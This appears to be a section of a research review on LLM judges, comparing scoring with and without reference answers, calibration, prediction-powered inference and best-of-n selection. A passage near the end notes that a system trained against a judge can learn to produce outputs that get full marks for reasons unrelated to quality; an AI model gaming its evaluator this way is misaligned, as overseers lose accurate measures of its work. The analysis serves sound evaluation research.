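The reference made a large difference only where there was a single answer to check. GPT-5.2 was the best judge of final answers without a reference, at 71%, and gained 11 points with one, while GPT-4o-mini gained 40. For medical reviews and formatted reports, the reference made almost no difference on average, and the judges were poor with or without it. Some of the losses with a reference may be due to prompt length, since Chen and colleagues counted a judgement as wrong when the prompt was too long for the model.

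### Which tasks and uses survive

How much a judge loses without a reference depends mainly on where the information needed to grade the answer is. For tool calls and simple instructions, most of it is in the prompt, so a strong judge loses little. For finance and maths questions, the judge has to supply it, so it does worse on questions it can't solve itself, and better models will reduce that loss. For statistics drawn from thousands of records, the information is in neither the prompt nor the model, so even a better model can't recover it without access to the data.

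Judging code against a paper falls between these cases. The judge has the paper, which describes the method, so it can recognise a missing algorithm. But papers leave out details that researchers need to reproduce the results, and the authors' repository may be the only place that records them. So we should expect a reference-free judge to catch gross failures and miss finer ones, which is roughly what the PaperCompiler ablation found.

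Ranking systems, sense (a), is the use that suffers least when the reference is withheld. A strong judge preserved most of the ranking of the solar-cell systems and all of the ranking of the voice models when its scores were averaged with a second judge's. The main danger is a system whose mistakes are unusually convincing, which new methods for retrieving or presenting information can easily produce.

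How well a judge compares outputs for the same task, sense (b), depends on whether it could do the task itself. GPT-4o's kappa on pairs of answers, which measures this directly, was 0.78 on questions it could answer and 0.30 on questions it couldn't. An overall figure would hide this difference, and in production nobody knows which questions the judge can answer.

Reference-free judgements fail at reporting a level, sense (c), in nearly every study here. They inflated scores by 5 to 7 points for the voice models, averaged over both judges, by nearly 14 points for the SQL system with Opus as the judge, and by over 40 points across all the solar-cell systems with Qwen3-8B as the judge.

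Selecting outputs, which is part of sense (d), depends on what share of the accepted answers are correct. The solar-cell error rates give this figure. With the key, over 99% of the answers that Opus accepted were correct. Without it, 62% were, so more than a third of a dataset built from those answers would be wrong. Of the answers that Qwen3-8B accepted without the key, 26% were correct, barely better than picking answers at random.

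Results for training, the other part of sense (d), are more mixed. Shi and colleagues first trained two small models to imitate reference answers from DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model. Each model then wrote new answers, judged them itself and trained on its own preferences. On two chat benchmarks, judging without the references produced 70% to 87% of the improvement gained by judging with them. In a repeat with one of the models and references from the weaker GPT-4o-mini, the share was 89% on one benchmark but only 6% on the other. LLM judges scored both benchmarks by comparing the answers with GPT-4's, so these results show that training without references can make answers more appealing to a judge, but not how many of the answers were correct.

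## When the reference-based score is itself a poor standard

A researcher who validates a reference-free judge by its correlation with a reference-based judge treats the reference-based scores as the standard. That is usually reasonable if experts have checked the references and each question has one right answer. In other cases, the reference may be wrong, the judge may not follow it, or the reference may be only one of many good answers. These problems distort the reference-based score in different ways, and some even increase agreement between the two protocols.

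### References with wrong answers

GPT-4 wrote MT-Bench's reference answers for maths and reasoning questions, and the benchmark's standard scoring method shows these answers to the judge. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed all 40 and found that 15 were either incorrect or inconsistent (the final answer was right but the reasoning was invalid).

In the worst case, where all 15 had wrong final answers and a judge followed them exactly, a system that answered every question correctly would score 62.5%, while GPT-4 would score 100% if it repeated its own answers. The real distortion is smaller because some of those answers were right, but it still favours any system that makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the answer key.

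Krumdick and colleagues also tested how wrong references affect judges, by editing human-written references to make the answer wrong while keeping the style the same. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' kappa was 0.69 with a correct reference, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with a wrong one. Even on questions that a judge had answered correctly itself, kappa fell from 0.56 without a reference to 0.22 with a wrong one.

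These figures give a rough idea of how many bad references a benchmark can tolerate. If a share *w* of the references is wrong, and kappa averages in proportion (which is only approximately true), the reference-based judge reaches about

0.69 − 0.48*w*.

This falls to 0.46, the level without references, when *w* is about 0.48. If *w* were 37.5%, as in MT-Bench, it would be 0.51, so references would lose most of their benefit. A reference-free judge that disagreed with such scores might well be better than the reference-based one.

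### Judges that overrule the reference

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLM judges follow a reference that conflicts with what they learned in training. It took about 1,000 short factual questions from each of three datasets and 452 from a fourth, and replaced the correct references with false ones. In a random swap, the new reference was another answer of the same type from the same dataset, such as a different person's name. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer.

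GPT-4o then wrote two one-sentence answers to each question, one matching the original reference and one matching the false one. Thirteen judges graded both answers against both references. The right verdict depends only on whether the answer matches the reference in the prompt, so the judge needs no knowledge of the subject.

On SciQ, a set of science questions, random swaps cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8%. Plausible swaps cut it from 99.1% to 77.1%. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset. The judges that failed did so in different ways, as the results for random swaps on SciQ show:

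| Judge | Accepted the sentence that matched the false reference | Rejected the sentence that contradicted it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.3% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3 4B, thinking mode | 92.7% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 91.8% |

GPT-4o rejected nearly everything. Llama usually accepted the true answer even though the reference contradicted it, and the small Qwen model tended to accept both sentences.

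Changing the prompt helped only partly. When Lee and colleagues told GPT-4o to rely solely on the reference, its loss on SciQ under random swaps shrank from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason first raised that loss to 66.2 points but reduced the loss under plausible swaps. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them GPT-4o appealed to its own knowledge.

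Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capability doesn't solve the problem. Their evidence supports this for model size, since some larger Qwen models did worse than smaller ones. But GPT-5 was almost unaffected, and Qwen3 30B lost 13.8 points on SciQ in thinking mode, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version. Models trained to reason at length seem to follow references better, which is mildly reassuring about Paper2Code, where o3-mini-high is the judge.

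It is also debatable whether this behaviour is a fault. In one of the test cases, the false reference gives Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and a judge that rejects it is right about the book. A correct reference and a mistaken judge would be more worrying, but the results for that case are better. Lee and colleagues took questions that each judge had answered differently from the original reference, and used the judge's own answer as the swapped reference. Accuracy was almost the same with either reference. This suggests that judges usually follow a reference when their own answer is merely mistaken, and reject it when they are confident that it is false.

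A judge that mostly ignores the reference will give an output about the same score with or without it in the prompt, so this fault raises the correlation between the two protocols. If the judge ignored the reference completely, only sampling noise would keep the correlation below 1. A high correlation may therefore mean either that the judge doesn't need the reference or that it barely used the reference when it was provided.

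### One good answer among many

A correct reference can mislead a judge that uses it. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* tested this on news summaries, where an article can have many acceptable summaries. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked 632 sentences for factual errors, 320 of which human annotators had marked as wrong. It received the summary alone, with a human-written reference summary, with the original article, or with both.

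| Shown with the summary | Balanced accuracy | Share of flagged sentences that were wrong | Correct sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.565 | 54% | 80% |
| Reference summary | 0.552 | 54% | 85% |
| Article | 0.769 | 74% | 31% |
| Article and reference summary | 0.618 | 58% | 70% |

Giving the judge only the reference worked no better than giving it neither the reference nor the article. Adding the reference to the article removed 82% of the gain in precision (the third column) that the article had brought. The judge found 93% of the errors with both texts, up from 84% with the article alone, but only because it flagged far more sentences of every kind. Two repeats gave almost the same balanced accuracy.

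The likely reason is that the judge marks a fact as an error whenever the reference summary leaves it out, even when the article contains it. Comparing two short summaries is also easier than searching an article for the relevant passage, so a judge given both the reference and the article may rely on the reference. This is an interpretation, because the experiment measured the effect but not its cause.

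The result reverses when a question has a single right answer. On 500 pairs of correct and hallucinated answers, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.919 with the reference answer, 0.852 with a passage containing the relevant knowledge, and 0.645 with neither. Adding the reference to the passage raised balanced accuracy by 0.051. Part of the reference's advantage arises because a correct answer more or less repeats it. The share of hallucinated answers caught is a fairer comparison, and the gap there was smaller, with 0.882 for the reference and 0.850 for the passage. Each of these results comes from one judge and one dataset.

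Paper2Code falls between the two tasks. A paper's method can have many sound implementations, and the reference-based judge sees the paper alongside just one, much as Gemini saw the article alongside the reference summary. If the effect carries over, some of the one-point gap between the protocols comes from the reference-based judge being too strict. But a repository records settings that the paper omits, while a reference summary adds nothing comparable to its article, so the news result can't show how much of the gap is due to excess strictness.

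### Translation metrics with and without references

Machine translation has the longest-running comparison of reference-based and reference-free scores. WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, collects human ratings of translations, and research teams compete to build metrics that predict them. Some metrics compare a translation with a reference translation. Others, called quality estimation metrics, use only the source text and the translation.

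Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, report results for 14 language pairs with references that professionals had translated from scratch. The system-level measure shows how well a metric's comparisons between translation systems match those of human raters, including how certain each difference is. The segment-level measure is the share of pairs of translations of the same passage that the metric orders, or ties, as the raters did. Three metrics competed in closely matched versions:

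| Metric | System level, with reference | System level, without | Segment level, with reference | Segment level, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TASER (prompts OpenAI's o3) | 0.846 | 0.833 | 0.549 | 0.499 |
| MetricX-25 (trained on human ratings) | 0.727 | 0.681 | 0.539 | 0.524 |
| COMET22 and COMETKiwi22 (trained on human ratings) | 0.709 | 0.526 | 0.539 | 0.484 |

The reference helped every metric at both levels. For the strongest judge, it helped very little in comparing systems (sense a) and rather more in comparing outputs (sense b).

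The choice of metric mattered more than the presence of a reference. GPT-4.1, prompted without references, scored 0.849 at the system level and tied for first place with the reference-based version of TASER. At the segment level, where metrics score single passages, it scored only 0.489. chrF, a simple formula that counts the character sequences a translation shares with the reference, scored 0.554. GPT-4.1 did no better at this level than a control metric that used only the translation, without the source or the reference, and scored 0.494.

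Lavie and colleagues were surprised by how strong the simple metrics were and did not fully explain it. They noted that the passages were longer than in earlier years and that the organisers had chosen them for their difficulty.

In 2026 the reference-free judges came out ahead at both levels. The Tencent Hunyuan Team (2026), in *Hy-MT3*, reproduces the organisers' results for eight priority translation directions:

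| Metric | Uses a reference | System level | Segment level | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | 0.924 | 0.736 | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 0.920 | 0.735 | 0.828 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.890 | 0.601 | 0.746 |
| COMET22 | Yes | 0.862 | 0.610 | 0.736 |
| COMETKiwi22 | No | 0.724 | 0.426 | 0.575 |

The segment-level measure was different from the one used in 2025, so the numbers aren't comparable between years. More importantly, the WMT (2026) task description specified that any references would be machine translations, either post-edited by people or selected and reviewed by an automatic process. The reference-based metrics therefore used weaker references than the professional translations of 2025.

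*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the automatic references, which it calls pseudo-references, were made. Ten language pairs had no human references. Seven models translated 3,277 documents under up to five prompts each, reference-free metrics scored the candidates, and a selection program kept one translation per document. GPT-5.5 repaired a few of the weakest choices. Human raters then scored the pseudo-references alongside the competing systems. Some were level with the strongest systems, while others were up to 17 points worse on a 100-point scale.

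A metric that rewards similarity to a reference will penalise a system for translating better than that reference. The pseudo-references also make the two kinds of metric less distinct, because they were selected mostly with MetricX, a reference-free metric. A reference-based score on those pairs partly measures closeness to the translations that MetricX scored highly.

The 2026 results show that a strong reference-free LLM judge beats older metrics that use imperfect references. They don't show whether Gemini 3.6 Flash would do better with a good human reference, because the published comparison doesn't include a version that was given one. The matched pairs from 2025 are still better evidence on that question.

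### The case against reference-free metrics

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, argue that researchers should use reference-free metrics only to diagnose how models behave, not to measure progress, because using such a metric amounts to evaluating one text-generating model with another.

Let f(x, y) be the metric's score for a translation y of a source text x. Anyone who picks the y with the highest score for each x has a translation system, and the metric would rate that system above all others. A high score therefore means that a translation resembles that system's output. Deutsch and colleagues conclude that developers can search for high-scoring outputs directly, that the metric gives higher scores to models similar to its own, and that it can give lower scores to better translations, including human ones. A human reference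 adds information that no search over f(x, y) can supply.

Later evidence supports the warning about optimisation, but it also shows that references give only partial protection. Some systems in the 2025 competition had used automatic metrics to improve their output. When Lavie and colleagues excluded these systems, MetricX-25's system-level score rose from 0.681 to 0.747 without references and from 0.727 to 0.749 with them, so the references had given MetricX some protection. But COMET22, which also uses references, rose from 0.709 to 0.770, more than its reference-free counterpart did. The scores of chrF and TASER hardly changed.

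UvA-MT, a 2025 entry, came close to putting the argument into practice. It scored a translation by the probability its own language model assigned to the text, and the same model also competed as a translation system. The metric's system-level score was 0.466, the lowest of any metric in the main table. A control given only the source text scored 0.509.

There is less evidence on whether LLM judges favour similar models in translation. In the study of voice agents, Gemini 2.5 Pro's apparent favouritism towards Google's model more than doubled when it judged without the reference, as the argument predicts. A high correlation over many systems doesn't rule out such favouritism, because a judge can overrate one system and still order the rest correctly.

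The blanket advice against measuring progress with reference-free metrics now looks too strong for translation. COMETKiwi22, a leading reference-free metric when Deutsch and colleagues wrote, is far behind current LLM judges. If the judge's implied translations are much better than those of the systems it grades, its preferences do less harm. They matter most when the systems are as good as the judge or share its underlying model. Machine-written references have the same weakness, since comparing an output with GPT-4's answer also uses one model to evaluate another.

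### When the two judges disagree

A low correlation between the protocols shows that something is wrong with at least one of them, but not which. Suppose that true quality has a variance of 1 and that each score adds its own independent error. If the error variances are *a* for the reference-based score and *b* for the reference-free one, the correlation between them is

1 / √((1 + *a*)(1 + *b*)).

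Swapping *a* and *b* leaves the result unchanged. The table adds a third case, in which the judge ignores the reference and gives the same score under both protocols:

| Case | Correlation between protocols | Reference-based score's correlation with quality | Reference-free score's correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty references (*a* = 1, *b* = 0.25) | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Weak reference-free judge (*a* = 0.25, *b* = 1) | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
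| Judge ignores the reference (one shared error, variance 1) | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

A researcher who has only the first column would reject the better judge in the first case and approve a mediocre one in the third. To tell the cases apart, the researcher needs a third standard that doesn't share the faults of either score.

The pseudo-references show how such a standard can overturn a consensus among metrics. The three reference-free metrics that Kanojia and colleagues used correlated with one another at 0.79 to 0.87 over about 80,000 candidate translations. But a language-identification program flagged 154 of the 3,277 translations chosen by an early version of their selection as being in the wrong language. Most were fluent Russian or Ukrainian instead of Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian. None of the three metrics had caught the problem. Adding a penalty for the wrong language reduced the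 count to zero.

The metrics agreed mainly because all three scored usable translations higher than broken ones. Among the translations that human raters judged best in 2025, the correlation with human scores was 0.50 for MetricX, 0.17 for xCOMET and 0.07 for CometKiwi. Any metric would correlate less strongly within such a narrow range of quality, but someone choosing among several good candidates is working in that range.

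The arbiter can also be wrong, as when the program mistook correct Indonesian for Malay in nine of the 154 documents. Human raters are even noisier. For *Hy-MT3*, ten professional annotators scored 651 translations between English and Chinese on a 100-point scale, and their scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points. Experts then revised the scores and averaged them into a gold standard. The annotators' original scores agreed with this standard on which of two translations was better only 54.7% of the time on average, even though the standard came from their own ratings. An LLM judge agreed with it 59.9% of the time. A researcher who uses people to settle disagreements between two judges therefore needs several ratings of each output.

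## What more than correlation is needed to replace a reference-based judge

Before replacing a trustworthy reference-based score with a reference-free one, a researcher needs to know that the two lead to the same conclusions about the systems under test. Medical researchers have a similar problem when they measure a drug's effect on something quick to observe, such as heart rhythm, instead of its effect on survival.

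### Surrogates in clinical trials

A *surrogate endpoint* is a measurement that researchers use in place of the outcome that matters to patients. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, trace the formal study of surrogates to the statistician Ross Prentice. In 1989 Prentice proposed that a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. This requires the surrogate to predict the outcome and to account for the treatment's whole effect on it, so that once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment the patient received does not improve the prediction.

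A surrogate can predict the outcome well and still fail this second requirement. People with certain irregular heartbeats are more likely to die of heart disease, so drugs that suppress those beats looked as if they would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two such drugs on 1,498 people who had survived a heart attack. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, the investigators stopped the trial after following patients for an average of ten months, because those on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die as those on a placebo.

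*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses this case to illustrate the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment improves a surrogate that correlates with better outcomes but still makes outcomes worse. Irregular beats did predict death, but the drugs presumably did harm that could not be measured by counting irregular beats.

Statisticians now assess surrogates at two levels. The individual-level R² measures how well the surrogate predicts individual patients' outcomes. The trial-level R² measures how well a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome, and estimating it takes many trials. Weir and Taylor quote guidance from NICE, which assesses treatments for England's health service, that "relying solely on patient-level association is not sufficient".

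### The same requirement for judges

For LLM judges, the systems play the part of the treatments and their outputs play the part of the patients. The reference-free score F is the surrogate, and the reference-based score Y is the outcome. Prentice's requirement, applied to average scores, becomes

E[Y | F, system] = E[Y | F].

Outputs with the same reference-free score should have the same reference-based score on average, whichever system produced them. This has to hold for new systems as well as for those in the validation study.

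A correlation can be high when the requirement fails. Suppose system C is a new version of system B, and its developer tuned it until its outputs looked more complete:

| System | With reference, tasks 1–4 | Mean | Without reference, tasks 1–4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1.5 | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 2.5 |
| B | 2, 3, 3, 4 | 3.0 | 3, 4, 4, 5 | 4.0 |
| C | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 2.5 | 4, 4, 5, 5 | 4.5 |

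Over all 12 outputs, r is 0.89, and within each system it is exactly 1. But a reference-free score of 4 corresponds to a reference-based score of 3 for system B's outputs and 2 for system C's. Replacing B with C raises the reference-free average by half a point and lowers the reference-based average by half a point. Adding more systems like A and B to the benchmark would push r closer to 1 without making the reference-free score more reliable for judging C.

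Something like this happened in the PaperCompiler ablation, where removing context slicing raised the reference-free average and lowered the reference-based one. Comparing such changes gives the equivalent of the trial-level R². The PaperCoder and PaperCompiler ablations provide eight changes. When each is expressed as the effect of adding a component, the changes in the two scores correlate at 0.49, which is an R² of 0.24. Across individual repositories, the scores correlate at 0.79, which is an R² of 0.62. Eight changes are far too few to estimate the correlation precisely (the 95% interval runs from about −0.33 to 0.89), and the two ablations had different designs. But this is the correlation a developer needs to know when using the judge to choose components.

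Prentice's requirement is stricter than most uses need. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it a very high and probably unrealistic standard, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* considers it conceptually important but of limited practical use. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose a weaker condition for anyone who only wants a system's average score. If f(F) is the reference-based score predicted from F, the prediction errors Y − f(F) must average zero for that system, though individual predictions can be wrong. Anyone with references for a sample of the system's outputs can check this.

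### Calibration on a small referenced subset

*Calibration* means learning the function f from outputs that have both scores. Sunkavalli's two corrections, subtracting a constant and fitting a straight line, are simple versions. Landesberg and Narayan use isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases as the reference-free score rises. In another version they add response length as an input, because judges often favour long answers.

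A calibration learned on some systems can fail on others. In the invented example, a researcher who calibrated on systems A and B would learn to subtract one point. System C would then score 3.5, although its reference-based average is 2.5, and it would still rank above B.

The solar-cell study shows how large the damage can be. The earlier formula for the accuracy a judge reports, solved for the true accuracy *p*, gives a correction based on the share of wrong answers accepted (*f*) and the share of correct answers rejected (*m*):

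*p* = (reported accuracy − *f*) / (1 − *f* − *m*).

With Claude Opus 5.5's overall error rates without the answer key (*f* = 11.1%, *m* = 30.7%), the formula raises its estimate for the SQL system from 66.4% to 95%, much further from the true figure of 52.6%. The overall rates fail here because Opus was unusually lenient with that system.

The mix of good and bad outputs in the calibration subset also matters. Landesberg and Narayan compared their method with this kind of correction, which uses error rates, on 9,999 pairs of chatbot answers, where answer A was better about half the time. Their method was much more precise when the calibration pairs had the same mix. But its estimates were too low by 0.14 when A won 30% of the calibration pairs, and too high by 0.14 when A won 70%. The correction from error rates stayed within 0.007 on average. A researcher who can't match the mix may do better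 with error rates, provided those rates are the same in the calibration subset as in the full set.

### Correcting an average

A more robust approach is to collect some references for the system under test and use them to correct its reference-free average. Suppose the judge gives 1,000 of the system's outputs an average score of 4.60 without references. The researcher draws another 100 tasks at random from the same population and pays experts to write references for them. The judge scores the system's outputs on these tasks both ways, and the average is 4.55 without references and 3.60 with them, a gap of 0.95. The corrected average is 4.60 − 0.95 = 3.65.

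The researcher could have ignored the reference-free scores and reported 3.60. Those scores help because they show that the 100 sampled outputs were slightly worse than usual, by 0.05 points.

Statisticians call this method *prediction-powered inference*. It is older than the name, since Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, point out that survey researchers have long used the same formula as the "difference estimator". In general, with *n* referenced and N unreferenced outputs, the estimate is

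Ȳₙ + λ(F̄_N − F̄ₙ),

where Ȳₙ and F̄ₙ are the two average scores on the referenced outputs and F̄_N is the reference-free average on the rest. Setting λ to 1 gives the 3.65 above, and setting it to 0 ignores the cheap scores. For any fixed λ the estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is, because F̄_N and F̄ₙ have the same expected value and their difference averages zero.

A poor judge can still add noise to the estimate. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), when unreferenced outputs are plentiful, λ = 1 beats using the referenced outputs alone only if the variance of F is less than twice its covariance with Y. If F and Y have the same variance, their correlation r must exceed 0.5.

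*PPI++* (2023) avoids this problem by choosing λ to suit the judge. The best value is Cov(Y, F) / ((1 + *n*/N)Var(F)), which shrinks toward zero when the reference-free score carries little information. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the resulting variance:

(σ_Y²/*n*) × (1 − *r*²N/(*n* + N)).

The first factor is the variance from the referenced outputs alone, and the second reduces it. When N is much larger than *n*, the second factor approaches 1 − *r*².

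### What a correlation of 0.79 is worth

For *r* = 0.79, 1 − *r*² is 0.376, so with unlimited unreferenced outputs, 100 referenced outputs give an average as precise as 100/0.376, or about 266, would give alone. With only 400 unreferenced outputs, the average is as precise as one from about 200 referenced outputs alone.

That saving is useful but much smaller than the phrase "reliable proxy" suggests. A researcher who relied on the correlation alone would collect no references for a new system, but under the formula they would still need 38% as many as before.

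The 0.79 is also probably the wrong correlation to use. It appears to pool five methods, but a single method's average depends on the correlation within that method, estimated at roughly 0.67 in the earlier decomposition. Chen, Guo and Li show that comparing two systems on the same tasks depends on the correlation between the *differences* in the two scores. No published figure exists for Paper2Code, but the earlier illustration of agreement within papers used 0.35.

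| Quantity to estimate | Correlation | Remaining variance | 100 referenced outputs do the work of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, using the published correlation | 0.79 | 0.376 | 266 |
| Average of one method | 0.67 | 0.551 | 181 |
| Difference between two methods | 0.35 | 0.878 | 114 |

Older automatic metrics saved even less. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018) applied the same idea to human ratings of generated text. In its examples, combining 100 ratings with a metric gave an estimate as precise as 103 to 116 ratings would give alone.

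These figures assume that the researcher knows the best λ. In practice, the researcher has to estimate it from the same small set of referenced outputs, which makes the result somewhat less precise. Mani and colleagues show that, for normally distributed scores, the tuned estimate beats the plain average only if r exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2). This threshold is 0.24 for 20 references and 0.10 for 100. An r of 0.79 is well above both, but the threshold can matter for differences between similar systems. They also find that using the same outputs to choose λ and to calculate the margin of error makes the margin too narrow. Their remedy is to split the outputs in half, choose λ on each half, and apply it to the other.

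The method depends on several assumptions:

- The referenced outputs must be a random sample of the outputs the average is meant to describe. If some outputs had a higher chance of selection, the researcher needs to know the chances and reweight the scores.
- The judge model, prompt and number of runs must be the same for both groups.
- Nobody should have used the sampled references to develop the judge's prompt or the system.
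- Outputs that share a task must count as a cluster when calculating the margin of error.

The sample must be random, which rules out the most convenient references, such as the released code in Paper2CodeBench. Correcting scores for papers without code means paying experts either to implement a random sample of those papers or to grade the generated repositories carefully enough that their scores can replace Y.

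The correction also removes only the difference between F and Y. If the reference-based judge makes the same mistake as the reference-free one, or penalises valid answers that differ from the reference, that error remains in the corrected average.

### A test on five chatbots

*Causal Judge Evaluation* tested calibration and correction on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous chatbots. Five systems answered every prompt: the open model Llama 3.3 70B; the same model with a different random seed; one with a different system prompt; the much larger Llama 3.1 405B; and one that gave deliberately unhelpful answers.

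The cheap scores came from GPT-4.1 nano and the expensive ones from GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much. Neither judge saw a reference, so the study is about replacing an expensive judge with a cheap one. The same statistics apply to replacing a reference-based judge with a reference-free one, but the results don't show how well the method works in that case.

With GPT-5 scores for 5% of the outputs, the calibrated scores put 99% of pairs of systems in the right order. Averaged over all the sample sizes and label fractions that Landesberg and Narayan tried, the best version of their method ordered 94.4% of pairs correctly, compared with 90.9% for the cheap judge's raw scores. This part of the test was not very demanding, because four of the ten pairs include the unhelpful system and should be easy to order.

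Calibration made a much bigger difference to the level of the scores, cutting the typical error on a 0–1 scale from 0.083 to 0.023. When Landesberg and Narayan calculated ordinary 95% confidence intervals from the raw scores, none of the intervals contained the true average in any of 50 repeats. Those intervals account for the limited number of prompts but not for the judge's bias. Intervals that included the correction and the uncertainty in the calibration contained the true average about 95% of the time.

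With 1,000 prompts and 5% of them labelled, about 90% of the remaining variance came from the calibration. Extra labels then help far more than extra scores without labels.

Landesberg and Narayan then checked whether a calibration learned on the original Llama model applied to the other four systems, by testing whether the average prediction error was zero for each. The rerun, the different prompt and the larger model passed. The unhelpful system failed because its predicted scores were 0.31 too high on average, although it still ranked last. When a system fails, their rule is to recalibrate with labels from that system or decline to report its absolute score.

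The same check showed that when GPT-4o mini judged programs it had written itself, its calibrated scores were 0.065 too high, measured against unit tests.

Passing the check is weak evidence when the sample is small. If the gaps between predicted and true scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the 95% confidence interval for the mean gap across 50 references extends about 0.14 points either side, so a bias of 0.1 could easily go unnoticed. It is better to decide in advance how large a bias is acceptable and to require the whole confidence interval to lie within that range.

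### Picking the highest-scoring output

Corrected averages don't help anyone choose between individual outputs. Many developers use a judge for *best-of-n selection*, in which a model writes several answers and the judge picks one. The natural measure of success is the share of the possible gain that the judge captures:

(average quality of chosen outputs − average quality of random choices) / (average quality of the best outputs − average quality of random choices).

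A simple model links this share to *r*, the correlation between the judge's score and quality *within* tasks. Suppose both are standardised within each task, and quality equals *r* × score plus an error unrelated to the score. If the highest of *n* scores is Eₙ on average, the output with that score has an expected quality of *r*Eₙ. Perfect selection would achieve Eₙ, so the judge captures a share *r* of the possible gain.

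Landesberg tested five judges on 500 prompts with four answers each, and the results are close to this prediction:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Share of gain captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

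The overall correlation overstated how well every judge performed. The gold labels may also inflate GPT-5.2's results, because the prompts and systems appear to be those of *Causal Judge Evaluation*, where the labels came from GPT-5, a closely related model.

Adding bad answers to an experiment can raise the overall correlation without improving the judge. When Landesberg added deliberately bad answers to the main experiment, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its share of the possible gain rose from 21% to 67%, but it was no better at choosing between good answers. A benchmark that includes weak baselines, as Paper2CodeBench does, can exaggerate a judge's usefulness for selection in the same way.

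In a pilot closer to ordinary use, all the candidate answers came from one model. The overall correlation was 0.70, but the judge captured only 2% of the possible gain. That figure is very uncertain because the pilot had only 24 prompts. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found a similar weakness in judges of research agents. The judges were less accurate at picking a verified run from a group than at comparing it with one flawed alternative at a time. The drop was largest when they had to compare long records of the agents' work.

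Calibrating a judge's scores with a rising curve can't improve its selection of outputs, because their order stays the same. In Landesberg's tests, calibration improved the overall correlation by about 23% but lowered the share of gain captured by 0.3 percentage points. Asking the judge to compare answers directly works better than scoring in some settings, as in the earlier two-answer test. But it did worse when Landesberg compared all pairs of four answers under a fixed budget.

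Selection also makes the reference-free score overstate progress. In the simple model, the chosen output's score rises by Eₙ, but its quality rises by only *r*Eₙ. If *r* is 0.67, about a third of the gain in score does not reflect a gain in quality.

Rare exploitable errors add to the problem. If one output in fifty gets full marks for a reason unrelated to its quality, the correlation hardly changes. A set of four candidates has only an 8% chance of containing such an output, but a set of 100 has an 87% chance, and the judge will probably choose it. Training against the judge increases the risk further, because the system can learn to produce such outputs more often. Landesberg tested only selection with a fixed judge, so none of these figures shows how reliable a judge remains under training.

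### The alternative annotator test

A correlation with human scores leaves open how high it needs to be. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, answer this by comparing the LLM with individual human annotators. Their test needs at least three annotators who have each scored the same 50 to 100 items, and it works as follows:

1. Set aside one annotator's scores.
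2. For each item, check whether the LLM or that annotator is closer to the remaining annotators. A tie counts in favour of both.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the LLM is at least as close, and the share on which the annotator is at least as close.
4. The LLM beats the annotator if its share is significantly greater than the annotator's share minus a margin ε.
5. Repeat for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The LLM passes if it beats at least half of them.

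Suppose three annotators score an output 3, 4 and 4, and the LLM scores it 4. If we set aside the first annotator, the LLM is closer to the other two, because it matches them exactly and the first annotator is a point away. If we set aside the second, the LLM and that annotator tie because they gave the same score.

The margin ε accounts for the LLM's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. A pass therefore doesn't mean the LLM is as good as a person. With ε at 0.2, an LLM that is at least as close on 70% of items can beat an expert in the test who is at least as close on 85%.

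Calderon and colleagues tried six LLMs on ten datasets. With plain prompts, none passed on MT-Bench or on SummEval, a set of expert ratings of summaries. Two models passed on SummEval when four scored examples were added to the prompt. Results also varied within the dataset of skin lesion images, where every model tested passed on questions about colour, but the models struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

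A higher correlation doesn't guarantee a better result on the test. On SummEval, GPT-4o's scores correlated with the human ones at 0.54, but it beat none of the annotators. On a set of ratings of prompt quality, GPT-4o mini's correlation was only 0.46, yet it beat 92% of the annotators. The human annotators correlated with one another at 0.74 on the summaries and 0.41 on the prompts, so a model could beat them on the prompts with a lower correlation. Calderon and colleagues think an uneven spread of scores on SummEval may also partly explain the mismatch.

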